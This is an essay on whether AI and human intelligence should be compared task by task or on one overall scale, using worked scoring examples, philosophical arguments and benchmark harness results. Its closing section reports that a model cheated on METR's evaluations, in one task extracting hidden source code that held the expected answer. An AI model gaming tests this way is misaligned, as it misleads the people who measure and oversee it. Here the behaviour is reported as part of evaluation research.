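# Judging intelligence by performance on particular tasks rather than on a single scale

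## Comparing agents on one target, on many, and overall

Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" to mean anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a crow, a chess program or a chatbot. People compare agents on single tasks ("this program plays better chess than that one") and overall ("this program is more intelligent than that one"), and there is a long-running dispute about what the overall comparisons mean. One side holds that intelligence consists of many specialised capabilities with no common measure, so a sound judgement always names a task and the circumstances in which the agent attempted it. Some opponents reply that theorists can define a single scale of intelligence, others that psychologists have already found one in the pattern of human test scores, and others that some important claims, such as that machines will overtake people, make no sense without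 one.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of intelligence that would settle whether to judge it by particular tasks or on a single scale. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathered about seventy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had defined intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance", Anne Anastasi had denied that it was a single ability, and Edwin Boring had identified it with whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter, who work on AI, repeatedly found the same elements (an agent in an environment, success at some goal, and adjustment to different goals and environments) and condensed them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Almost everyone in the dispute could accept that definition, but it does not specify how to compare two agents when each succeeds where the other fails.

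Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, offer a rubric for placing AI researchers between realism and pluralism about intelligence, and one row concerns comparisons. Realists, who think intelligence is a single universal capacity, say without qualification that X is more intelligent than Y. Thoroughgoing pluralists treat any comparison between unlike systems as a category error. A middle group says that X is more intelligent than Y at task T. Critics of the single scale sometimes get a reputation for refusing to compare anything, which is unfair to this group, because they can compare agents on any number of tasks without combining the results into an overall ranking.

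### Targets, conditions and capabilities

A target is a stated goal or task together with a criterion of success. For example, "win games against these opponents, with the percentage won as the score" is a target, but "chess" alone is not. The conditions are the environment, tools, time, budget and scoring rule under which the agent attempts the target. For AI systems, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists many of these conditions as "operational context": whether the evaluator reaches the system through a bare programming interface or a finished assistant, the configuration settings, the auxiliary tools, the limit on text or queries, and the hardware.

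A performance-relative judgement is a claim about how well a specific agent does on a specific target under specific conditions. An example is "This program won 95 of 100 games against those opponents, at ten minutes a side and without an opening book." This implies nothing about the program's overall intelligence or, strictly speaking, about how it will do in future games.

People usually want to know how an agent will do in next week's games, so they are asking about a capability, a lasting disposition to succeed at a class of tasks. An evaluator has to infer capability from performances. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes evaluation that stops at the test score from evaluation that tries to recover the hidden factors behind differences in scores. The second kind can be more informative but is generally harder, because any one task draws on several capabilities and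 the evaluator needs some account of how capability and difficulty together produce a result.

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence and performance, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models: a single test result can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of this because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model may be unable to answer the same test in the required format and still assign higher probability to the right completion. So even people who trust only judgements about particular targets rely on theory when they go from "won 95 games" to "plays chess well".

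### Three agents, three targets

Suppose three agents attempt three targets under the same conditions, and an examiner marks each attempt out of 100. The last two columns combine the marks in ways explained below.

| Agent | Chess | Translation | Navigation | Equal weights | Weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 20 | 51.7 | 75.5 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 63.3 | 56.0 |
| C | 45 | 75 | 55 | 58.3 | 51.0 |

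One agent dominates another when it does at least as well on every target considered and better on at least one. B dominates C because it scores higher on all three targets. We can therefore rank B above C without deciding how much chess matters relative to translation, since any way of adding up the scores that does not count success against an agent will put B first. Dominance depends on which targets are considered. If we added a fourth target on which C scores 90 and B scores 30, B would no longer dominate C.

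Economists and statisticians use the term "Pareto frontier" for the set of agents that no other agent dominates. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) looked for this frontier among the language models on Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. They used votes collected through July 2025, with code, mathematics and instruction-following as the targets, and found three models on the frontier. Their rule is slightly stricter than ordinary dominance, because they discard a model only if some rival is better on every target. A rival that ties with the model on even one target cannot eliminate it. They reason that a user who cares only about the tied target has no performance grounds for rejecting either model.

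Between A and B there is no dominance. A is far better at chess and far worse at the rest, so anyone who wants to rank the two must supply a weighting, that is, a degree of importance for each target, and then combine the marks into one number, a composite score:

composite = w₁ × chess + w₂ × translation + w₃ × navigation, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

On the same scores, B wins 63.3 to 51.7 with equal weights, but A wins 75.5 to 56 with a weight of 0.7 on chess and 0.15 on each of the other two targets. A leads B by 45 marks at chess and trails by 40 on each of the others, so if w₁ is the weight on chess, A comes out ahead exactly when 45w₁ > 40(1 − w₁), or w₁ > 8/17 (about 0.47). How the remaining weight is divided between translation and navigation makes no difference.

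Equal weighting still involves a choice, because the overall result can depend on which targets the examiner lists. Suppose the examiner replaces chess with three targets (blitz, standard and correspondence chess) and each agent repeats its old chess mark on all three. Equal weights over the resulting five targets now put A ahead, 69 to 58.

Evaluators of language models make such choices routinely. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports two composites from one set of benchmarks (standard tests), one averaging each model's accuracy and the other its rank, with every benchmark counting equally. The two methods can disagree. Among the three agents above, C is nearly seven points ahead of A on average marks, but they tie on average rank because A comes first once and last twice, while C comes last once and second twice.

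### Orders, scales and partial orders

Ranking things gives less information than measuring them. A ranking specifies which of any two agents is higher, or that they tie, and it is transitive, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z. It does not specify how far apart they are. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On a scale with equal units, such as Celsius, a difference of ten degrees is the same size anywhere on the scale, but equal units alone do not make ratios meaningful. As the encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* explains, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero point is arbitrary. Such ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, whose zero point is not arbitrary.

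The classification comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). He thought that intelligence tests produce rankings whose steps are meant to be roughly equal. He warned that averages of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he did not want to ban such averages because they often led to useful results.

His warning applies to the example. If the chess marks show only who played better than whom, then 95, 50 and 45 could be replaced by 95, 10 and 5, which keep the agents in the same order. B's equal-weights composite then drops from 63.3 to 50, and A, still on 51.7, takes the lead, although the weights have not changed. A composite therefore needs not only weights but also units in which a mark gained at chess is comparable with a mark gained at translation. B still dominates C after the change, because dominance depends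 only on who did better at each target.

Dominance produces a partial order, which is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) formally defines dominance for language models, with accuracy and efficiency as the two targets, and gives a short proof that any finite group of models contains at least one that no other dominates. Being unranked is different from being tied. A and B are unranked, but if they were tied, any agent below B would also be below A. C is below B but unranked against A, since A wins at chess and C wins at everything else.

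Some methods of comparison do not yield even a partial order. In contests, X can beat Y, Y can beat Z, and Z can beat X. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a mathematical treatment of agents that earn rewards from environments, mentions that many practical ways of comparing agents are not transitive.

In this dispute, a "single scale" means only an order that ranks every agent. Many popular claims about intelligence need more than that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, observe that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless there is an order of intelligences to plot on the vertical axis. Exponential growth also requires units, because the shape of a curve depends on the distances between its points.

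### Incoherent, arbitrary or uninformative

The claim that agents cannot be ranked on one scale can mean at least three things. An overall ranking may be incoherent, because there is no fact about how agents rank overall. It may be arbitrary, because it depends on weights that nobody can justify. Or it may exist but be uninformative, because it leaves out what matters. The first and third objections are hard to combine, because a ranking that describes no fact has no information to lose.

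Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, come closest to calling the single scale incoherent. They hold that there is no disposition to perform tasks in general, so it is meaningless to say that one agent has more of it than another. In one of their examples, two tests have equal weight. One agent scores 1.0 on the first and 0 on the second, another scores 0.5 on both, and a believer in the single scale has to call them equally intelligent. This example alone shows little, because "equally intelligent" is a definite verdict, even if it may be an unhelpful one.

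Their remark about collections of tests is stronger. They argue that an average over such a collection measures performance on one more particular task, doing well on the collection. On this view, B's score of 63.3 is a fact about B but not about B's intelligence in general, so producing another composite cannot refute the charge of incoherence. A refutation would need a property that agents of every kind have to some degree, that a theorist can specify without first choosing favoured targets, and that puts the agents in order. The property might be given by a definition with a good claim to capture intelligence, or it might be an underlying cause of success that reappears when evaluators change the targets. A cause found only in humans would refute the charge only for humans. Dominance is a problem for the charge in its most sweeping form, because "better at everything" is an overall comparison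 and seems clear enough.

The arbitrariness objection accepts that rankings exist but holds that there are too many. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that assigns some system an intelligence level of 3.56, and they claim that there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. They do not construct a Model Y, so their claim that one always exists is a conjecture, though the two weightings of A and B show how little it takes to get a different result.

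To refute this charge, someone would have to justify a weighting on grounds other than liking the ranking it produces. A and B can be ranked without exact weights if every defensible weighting gives chess a weight on the same side of 8/17, and the ranking of B and C doesn't depend on the weights, so the charge can hold for some pairs and fail for others. Formal results on combining scores limit what such a justification could achieve. A practical purpose does supply weights. For example, a shipping firm that needs a navigator can put all the weight on navigation and choose B. But that ranks candidates for one job, and a defender of a single scale needs weights that don't depend on one employer's needs.

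The remaining objection, that the ranking is uninformative, is the most empirical of the three. The equal-weights composite ranks B above A for every purpose, even chess, where A scores 45 marks higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the general point that, to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated, putting them on a single scale loses a huge amount of information.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of this sort on about 89,000 Arena votes covering 52 language models and 116 languages. The best-fitting overall ranking gave the actual winner a probability of 70 per cent or more in only 10.3 per cent of votes. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last of the 52 models when only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages counted. At the same margin of error, five separate rankings together covered over 96 per cent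 of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21 per cent.

These figures support the charge, with two reservations. First, Arena tends to pair models of similar standing, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge, and that alone makes confident predictions rare. Second, separate rankings by language predicted votes much better than the overall ranking did, while separate rankings by task were hardly better than it. The overall ranking therefore left out mostly disagreement between groups of voters, and only to a small degree differences between abilities. A direct test would hold back one target and compare how well the composite alone and the full set of separate scores predict the agents' performance on it. The charge would fail if the composite predicted nearly as well, even for targets unlike those that went into it.

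## The argument that abilities are too varied to rank on one scale

The conjecture that every Model X has an equally plausible rival, Model Y, is one step in a longer argument. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
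2. There are enormously many goals and environments, and an agent can do well with some and badly with others.
3. There is no uniquely correct way to sort goals and environments into types, or to decide how much each type counts.
4. So any single measure of intelligence has a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.
5. So any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary.

The definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, and few people in the dispute would reject it. It makes intelligence a matter of degree, because even a very simple thing that uses information will reach some goals in some environments, and nothing finite will reach every goal in every environment. It also allows for learning, since an agent can count as able to do a task that it fails at first and masters later.

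Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate how many environments there are by pointing out how few of them suit people. In the deep sea or in interstellar space, almost all of a person's plans would fail at once. People also cannot sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They think that putting a server running a language model in a desert with no power source and calling the model unintelligent would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the sea. The server is a weak example, because a machine without power is not attempting anything, but the examples about people support the point well enough.

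A single scale would require a composite score that covered every type of cognitive task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for a formula in which serious incompetence at an important type of task lowers the total, so that a chess program can't rank highest through chess alone. But they still think the choices involved are arbitrary. For example, if one agent has far more "crystallized" intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and another has far more "fluid" intelligence (flexible reasoning about new problems), whoever designs the score has to decide how much knowledge makes up for how much reasoning.

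People usually make these choices by treating human abilities as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this standard keeps changing, since people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until computers mastered it. They also find it hard to justify in principle choosing humans rather than apes as the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* similarly criticises research on animal minds for comparing animals with human infants or setting them tasks that favour human strengths.

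The complaint about chess is weaker than the one about apes. Chess programs turned out to do little besides play chess, so people learned that chess skill was a poor sign of other abilities in a machine. That is a good reason to stop using chess as a benchmark.

### Vision, IQ tests and separate intelligences

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that much of the arbitrariness would go away if scientists could measure a real capacity that underlies success across many domains. They doubt that there is one, drawing on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several separate intelligences, such as linguistic, musical and spatial. They report his view as being that people are ready for some intellectual operations and unable to manage others, and have no all-purpose machinery for handling information.

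Chilson and Schwitzgebel use vision as an example. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to make computers do it. If "general intelligence" includes this ability along with solving verbal puzzles, it covers things that seem to have little in common, and theorists can combine them in different ways. If it excludes vision, it leaves out a large part of most people's thinking and much of what AI researchers have worked on. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same argument about grasping objects, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues.

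This is a good reason to doubt that one mechanism produces every ability, but a weaker reason to doubt that one scale could summarise the results, because the strengths of separate mechanisms can still be correlated. A person's left and right arms are separate, but people with a strong left arm usually have a strong right arm. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also credit Gardner with observing that intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. That would be a much stronger reason to doubt a single scale, but it is also the most contestable claim they take from him, because psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

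IQ tests rely on correlations between abilities. Language models can score above the human average on such tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it obvious that this does not establish human-level general intelligence. In people, the ability to solve IQ-test puzzles may go along with a broader set of abilities, but the same may not be true of a machine that solves the puzzles by other means.

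### What a strange mistake or a high score can show

Image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, make mistakes that no person would make. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, meaning that they work well on ordinary pictures but have not learned the concepts behind the labels.

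Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer an explanation from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments indicated that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that people cannot see. On this explanation, the classifier is using real information in a way that is foreign to us. People also make mistakes that might look silly to a creature that didn't share them. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and nobody treats this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

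Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for minds whose pattern of successes and failures is unlike ours, and "familiar intelligence" for minds that resemble our own. They use this contrast to caution sceptics about AI against inferring low general intelligence from one bizarre failure, and enthusiasts against inferring broad abilities from one high score, such as on an IQ test.

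Both rules are sensible, but neither depends on rejecting a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that if intelligence were one-dimensional, a single egregious mistake would show that a system is nowhere near our level. That would follow only if tasks had a fixed order of difficulty and every agent that passed a hard task also passed all the easier ones. People who believe in a single scale of human intelligence expect clever people to miss easy questions now and then, which is one reason their tests have many questions.

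A high score on one test is evidence of other abilities to the extent that the abilities correlate among agents of the same kind. A person's IQ score gives some information about how she will do at other mental tasks. Researchers would have to measure the correlations among AI systems before drawing the same conclusion about an AI system's score.

In "The Global Brain Argument", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI systems that exceed people in at least one respect and fall below them in others. She applied the term to chatbots of the Llama 2 generation, which far exceeded people at some tasks but struggled with others as basic as counting. She uses "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. A savant system would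 have to become worse at some things to qualify as strict AGI. Schneider therefore warns that anyone who waits for AI to act just like us before expecting superintelligence may be caught off guard.

Her warning holds even if there is a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit this with an analogy to a mountain. Every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but hikers can take different paths to it. Similarly, a machine could pass through a human level of overall intelligence with a very inhuman mix of strengths and weaknesses. Anyone who rejects the scale has to deny that the mountain has a definite summit and three-quarter mark, and the existence of savant systems doesn't show that it lacks them.

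### Humans as specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner and former Meta AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that humans have fully general intelligence. If humans did have it, defenders of a single scale could place other agents on that scale by how close they come to humans.

Goldfeder and colleagues think people conflate two claims when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about, reasoning abstractly and interpreting what they see. The other is that humans as a species can specialise in any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, because people first define generality by what humans do and then cite humans as the best example of it.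 They argue that evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, which would explain why walking seems easy to us but is hard for computers, while chess seems hard to us but is much easier for them. In their view, we have an illusion of generality because we don't notice the tasks outside our range.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time. If humans could adapt to any task, Carlsen should be an example of a human who has adapted to chess. But the best computers are far better than he is, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

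The example shows that the word "good", like "tall", depends on a comparison class. A tall jockey may be short for a man. But "taller than" and "plays better chess than" don't depend on a comparison class, and the example works only because people and machines can be ranked together at chess. It counts against using human performance as the measure of everything, but it doesn't settle whether agents can be ranked overall.

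Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, collects better evidence that human skill is specialised. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell hold that intelligence consists in doing "more with less", by finding a few general ideas and applying them to many problems. Kilov replies that people mostly do more with more. In one experiment he describes, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. The participants had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the researchers presented the story as part of a memory task and didn't hint that it was relevant, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another experiment, they told people to use the story as a hint, and everybody solved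 the problem.

Experts do not seem to be much more flexible. Kilov cites research in which radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. In another study, surgeons' years of practice did not correlate with their performance on a keyhole surgery simulator. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt, as it did for the better bridge players when researchers arbitrarily changed the rules of the game.

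These studies show that practice at one task often does little for another, but they don't show whether abilities correlate. Surgical training may do nothing for someone's chess, yet people who learn surgery quickly could still tend to learn chess quickly. A defender of the single scale can therefore accept all of Kilov's evidence and say that general intelligence lies in how quickly people learn. Kilov proposes that general intelligence can consist of an "archipelago of experts", a large collection of specialised skills with few connections between them, rather than concluding that it is an illusion. He also proposes that an AI system built this way should count as generally intelligent if humans do.

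### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had already said in a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that the term "artificial general intelligence" is a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". He went further in The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *EP20* (2025), released on 15 December, saying that general intelligence does not exist and that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence. He said that humans "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

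Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as quoted in The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thinks LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, which he takes as the practical lesson of the "no free lunch" theorem about learning methods. By "general" he means that a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He holds that human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. As for chess, he finds it amazing that humans invented the game at all, along with science and 747s, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

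Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they have not confused the two ideas, because they deny that humans have either kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if brains were, people's finite memory, time and attention would still limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Any finite agent can learn to solve only a tiny part of all possible problems. With *n* yes-or-no inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ ways of sorting them into two classes. Five inputs already allow more than four billion sortings. With many inputs, nearly all of the sortings follow no rule shorter than a complete list of the answers, so no agent with limited memory can learn them. If we count all possible problems equally, a person and a pocket calculator both score close to zero, and the count doesn't explain why a person can do so many more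 of the things people want done.

Hassabis's definition has a matching weakness. If people and large AI models are all approximate Turing machines, they are all general in his sense, and his definition can't show which is more intelligent. The differences between them come from speed, memory and experience, limits that his definition sets aside. His point about the invention of chess is better evidence for a difference in breadth, since people invented chess, aircraft and science, and no chess program has done so.

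Neither LeCun's view that humans are specialists nor Hassabis's view that brains are general settles whether there is a single scale. Someone who agrees with LeCun could still rank specialists by the breadth of their specialities. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves propose to judge AI by one quantity, the speed at which it learns new tasks. Someone who agrees with Hassabis could also deny that there is any correct way to rank general systems.

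### What follows if no weighting is uniquely correct

Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that Model Y will give "a very different result" from Model X, but models can give different results and still rank agents the same way. If one model gives a system 3.56 and another gives it 356, they may differ only in their units, like metres and centimetres. The argument threatens comparisons between agents only if plausible models rank the agents differently.

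Such reversals are easy to find if any weighting is allowed, because an agent that beats another on even one target comes out ahead when that target gets all the weight. A calculator beats a professor if only long division counts. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that the rival model is about as plausible as the original, and nobody finds it plausible to measure intelligence by long division alone. Their argument therefore depends on how often plausible weightings rank agents differently.

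Different weightings can produce the same ranking, as the three agents from earlier show. B dominates C. A, the chess specialist, beats B only if chess has more than 8/17 of the weight (about 0.47), and beats C only if chess has more than 7/17 (about 0.41). Suppose that people disagree about the weights but nobody can defend giving chess more than 0.4. Then every defensible weighting ranks B first, C second and A last, although there are infinitely many such weightings and none is uniquely correct. If the defensible weights for chess instead run from 0.3 to 0.45, B still always comes first, but the order of A and C depends on the weighting.

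Without a unique way to weight abilities, some pairs of agents may have no determinate order, though others may still be ranked overall. This is enough to refute a single scale in the strict sense, which would have to rank every pair, but it doesn't establish the writer Kevin Kelly's stronger view that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to accepting this when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They can say so without a privileged metric because nearly all the plausible ones agree. They also hold that an intelligence is more general the more goals and environments it covers, which commits them to saying that humans have the more general intelligence. They could add that generality is only one part of intelligence and that excellence at a few tasks also counts.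 The same method would then be to ask whether any plausible balance between breadth and excellence puts a chess machine above a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best reply is that our sense of which weightings are plausible comes from our own interests. We find it absurd to weight long division heavily because we have many other things to do. A creature with different needs might choose different weights. They think attempts to find weights that favour no creature are either hopeless or lead to many equally plausible composites. I think this reply is correct about creatures with very different needs, so a ranking on which all plausible weightings agree may hold only for beings roughly like us. This is a real limit, but people who compare AI systems with humans usually want to know about tasks that matter to humans.

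### Whether the number of abilities matters

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "massively multidimensional", but how much that counts against a single scale depends on how strongly the dimensions correlate. People's bodies also have a huge number of measurements, and clothes come in sizes because many of those measurements increase together.

Suppose there are 1,000 abilities, scores on each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and every pair of abilities has the same correlation, *r*. Model X averages the scores on *m* of these abilities, and Model Y averages the scores on *m* others. The correlation between their overall scores is *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*). This correlation determines how often the two models would rank a random pair of agents in opposite orders. The last column gives the share of the variation in any single ability that the average of all 1,000 accounts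 for.

| Correlation between abilities | Opposite rankings, 5 abilities per model | Opposite rankings, 500 abilities per model | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 2% | 50% |

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are entirely right when the abilities are uncorrelated. Model X and Model Y then agree no more than half the time, and an overall score is almost useless for predicting any particular ability. With even a weak correlation of 0.1, the rankings still conflict often when each model has five abilities, but with 500 they conflict for only 6 per cent of pairs, most of them close cases. So when abilities correlate positively, the choice of model matters less as the number of abilities grows, provided that each model spreads its weight widely. A model that gave most of its weight to chess would behave like a model with very few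 abilities.

The objection that an overall score loses information is much stronger. At a correlation of 0.1, the two large models nearly always rank the same agent ahead, but the average of all 1,000 scores accounts for only a tenth of the variation in any one ability. An employer looking for a translator would learn little from that average. Overall rankings can be fairly robust and still do little to predict how well an agent will perform a particular task.

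Abilities don't all correlate equally, and the correlations depend on which agents are compared. Among people, skill at chess and skill at translation might correlate positively. If we added a thousand chess programs that cannot translate, the correlation could vanish or turn negative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on such differences when they point to animals that excel at a few tasks and do poorly at most others. Their argument is therefore strongest for comparisons between very different kinds of agent and weaker for comparisons among people, whose abilities may well correlate positively.

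## Why a score belongs to the agent and its conditions together

Another argument for performance-relative judgements applies even to one agent attempting one task. If the agent's score changes when its tools or surroundings change, the score depends on the agent and the conditions together. Reporting the score without the conditions leaves out part of what produced it.

Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. They argue that this disposition belongs to a system made up of the agent and parts of its context, such as its surroundings, its tools and other agents. They call this thesis "extended intelligence".

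### Otto, Notto and Wotto

Barack and Jaegle's main example adapts a well-known one by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook. Their version has three men with the disease. Otto has no notebook and has to get from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. He makes wrong turns, but the regular street grid limits how lost he can get, and he arrives eventually. Notto has a notebook with directions for getting around Manhattan, and he succeeds much more reliably. Wotto goes hiking in the woods, loses his phone and can't find his way back to his car.

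A disposition implies that something would happen in certain circumstances. For example, a fragile glass would break if someone struck it. If Wotto by himself were disposed to navigate, he would navigate when he tried, unless something interfered. But he tries, nothing interferes, and he fails. So either the disposition doesn't exist or it belongs to something larger than Wotto. Barack and Jaegle think this holds for agents generally, because agents can't do most tasks without suitable surroundings. They compare an agent to one part of a simple circuit, in which a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb only when connected.

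They also consider the objection that the notebook may be something Notto needs without being part of what is intelligent. A plant, for example, needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They answer that we should exclude whatever the agent needs for every type of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do mathematics, so oxygen doesn't count as part of the intelligent system. The notebook does count, because Notto needs it for navigation in particular.

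One odd result of this answer is that the ball would be part of what is talented at tennis, because a player needs a ball for tennis but not for mathematics. Barack and Jaegle admit that their conditions may not settle every case.

The case for judging intelligence by performance on particular tasks doesn't depend on whether intelligence belongs to people alone. Someone who thinks it does can say that Notto is disposed to find the museum quickly with a notebook and slowly without one, but they still have to mention the notebook to describe the same facts.

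In another of Barack and Jaegle's examples, Fred is a master maker of stone axes in the Mousterian period, and George pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools with far less effort, but Fred outdoes his rivals after years of practice. Barack and Jaegle argue that we can't settle who is more intelligent by imagining Fred growing up in George's world. Fred succeeded partly because he could submit to a long apprenticeship and had the right family connections, and these might not help him in the year 3000. His success at home is therefore poor evidence of how he would do elsewhere, though there may still be a fact about how he would do.

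### One model in two harnesses

A harness is the software around an AI model that passes it information, carries out the actions it outputs, and controls its access to tools and its memory between steps. A harness can affect a model's performance as much as the notebook affects Notto's.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

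According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

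| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline scores come from different rows of the table, so they differ in effort as well as in harness. Changing the effort moves Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to vary. So adding a constant to Astra's score in one harness wouldn't reliably give its score in the other.

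People soon compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated widely alongside the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and that TNW had made the same comparison. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's lead in that harness is still large, at 55 points, but smaller than the 92 points suggested by comparing scores across harnesses.

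After Astra's release, Strands Agents reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and we can compare it with Astra's 99.9% only if both models played the same games. Astra scores twice as high as Opus 5 in the Standard harness, but if the claim is correct, the two score about the same when each has a harness that suits it.

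### One set of attempts and three scores

Astra played differently in the two harnesses. A score can also change when the agent's behaviour stays the same and only the scoring rule changes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time that human experts need for it. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which we can write as

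probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, and by that method it estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

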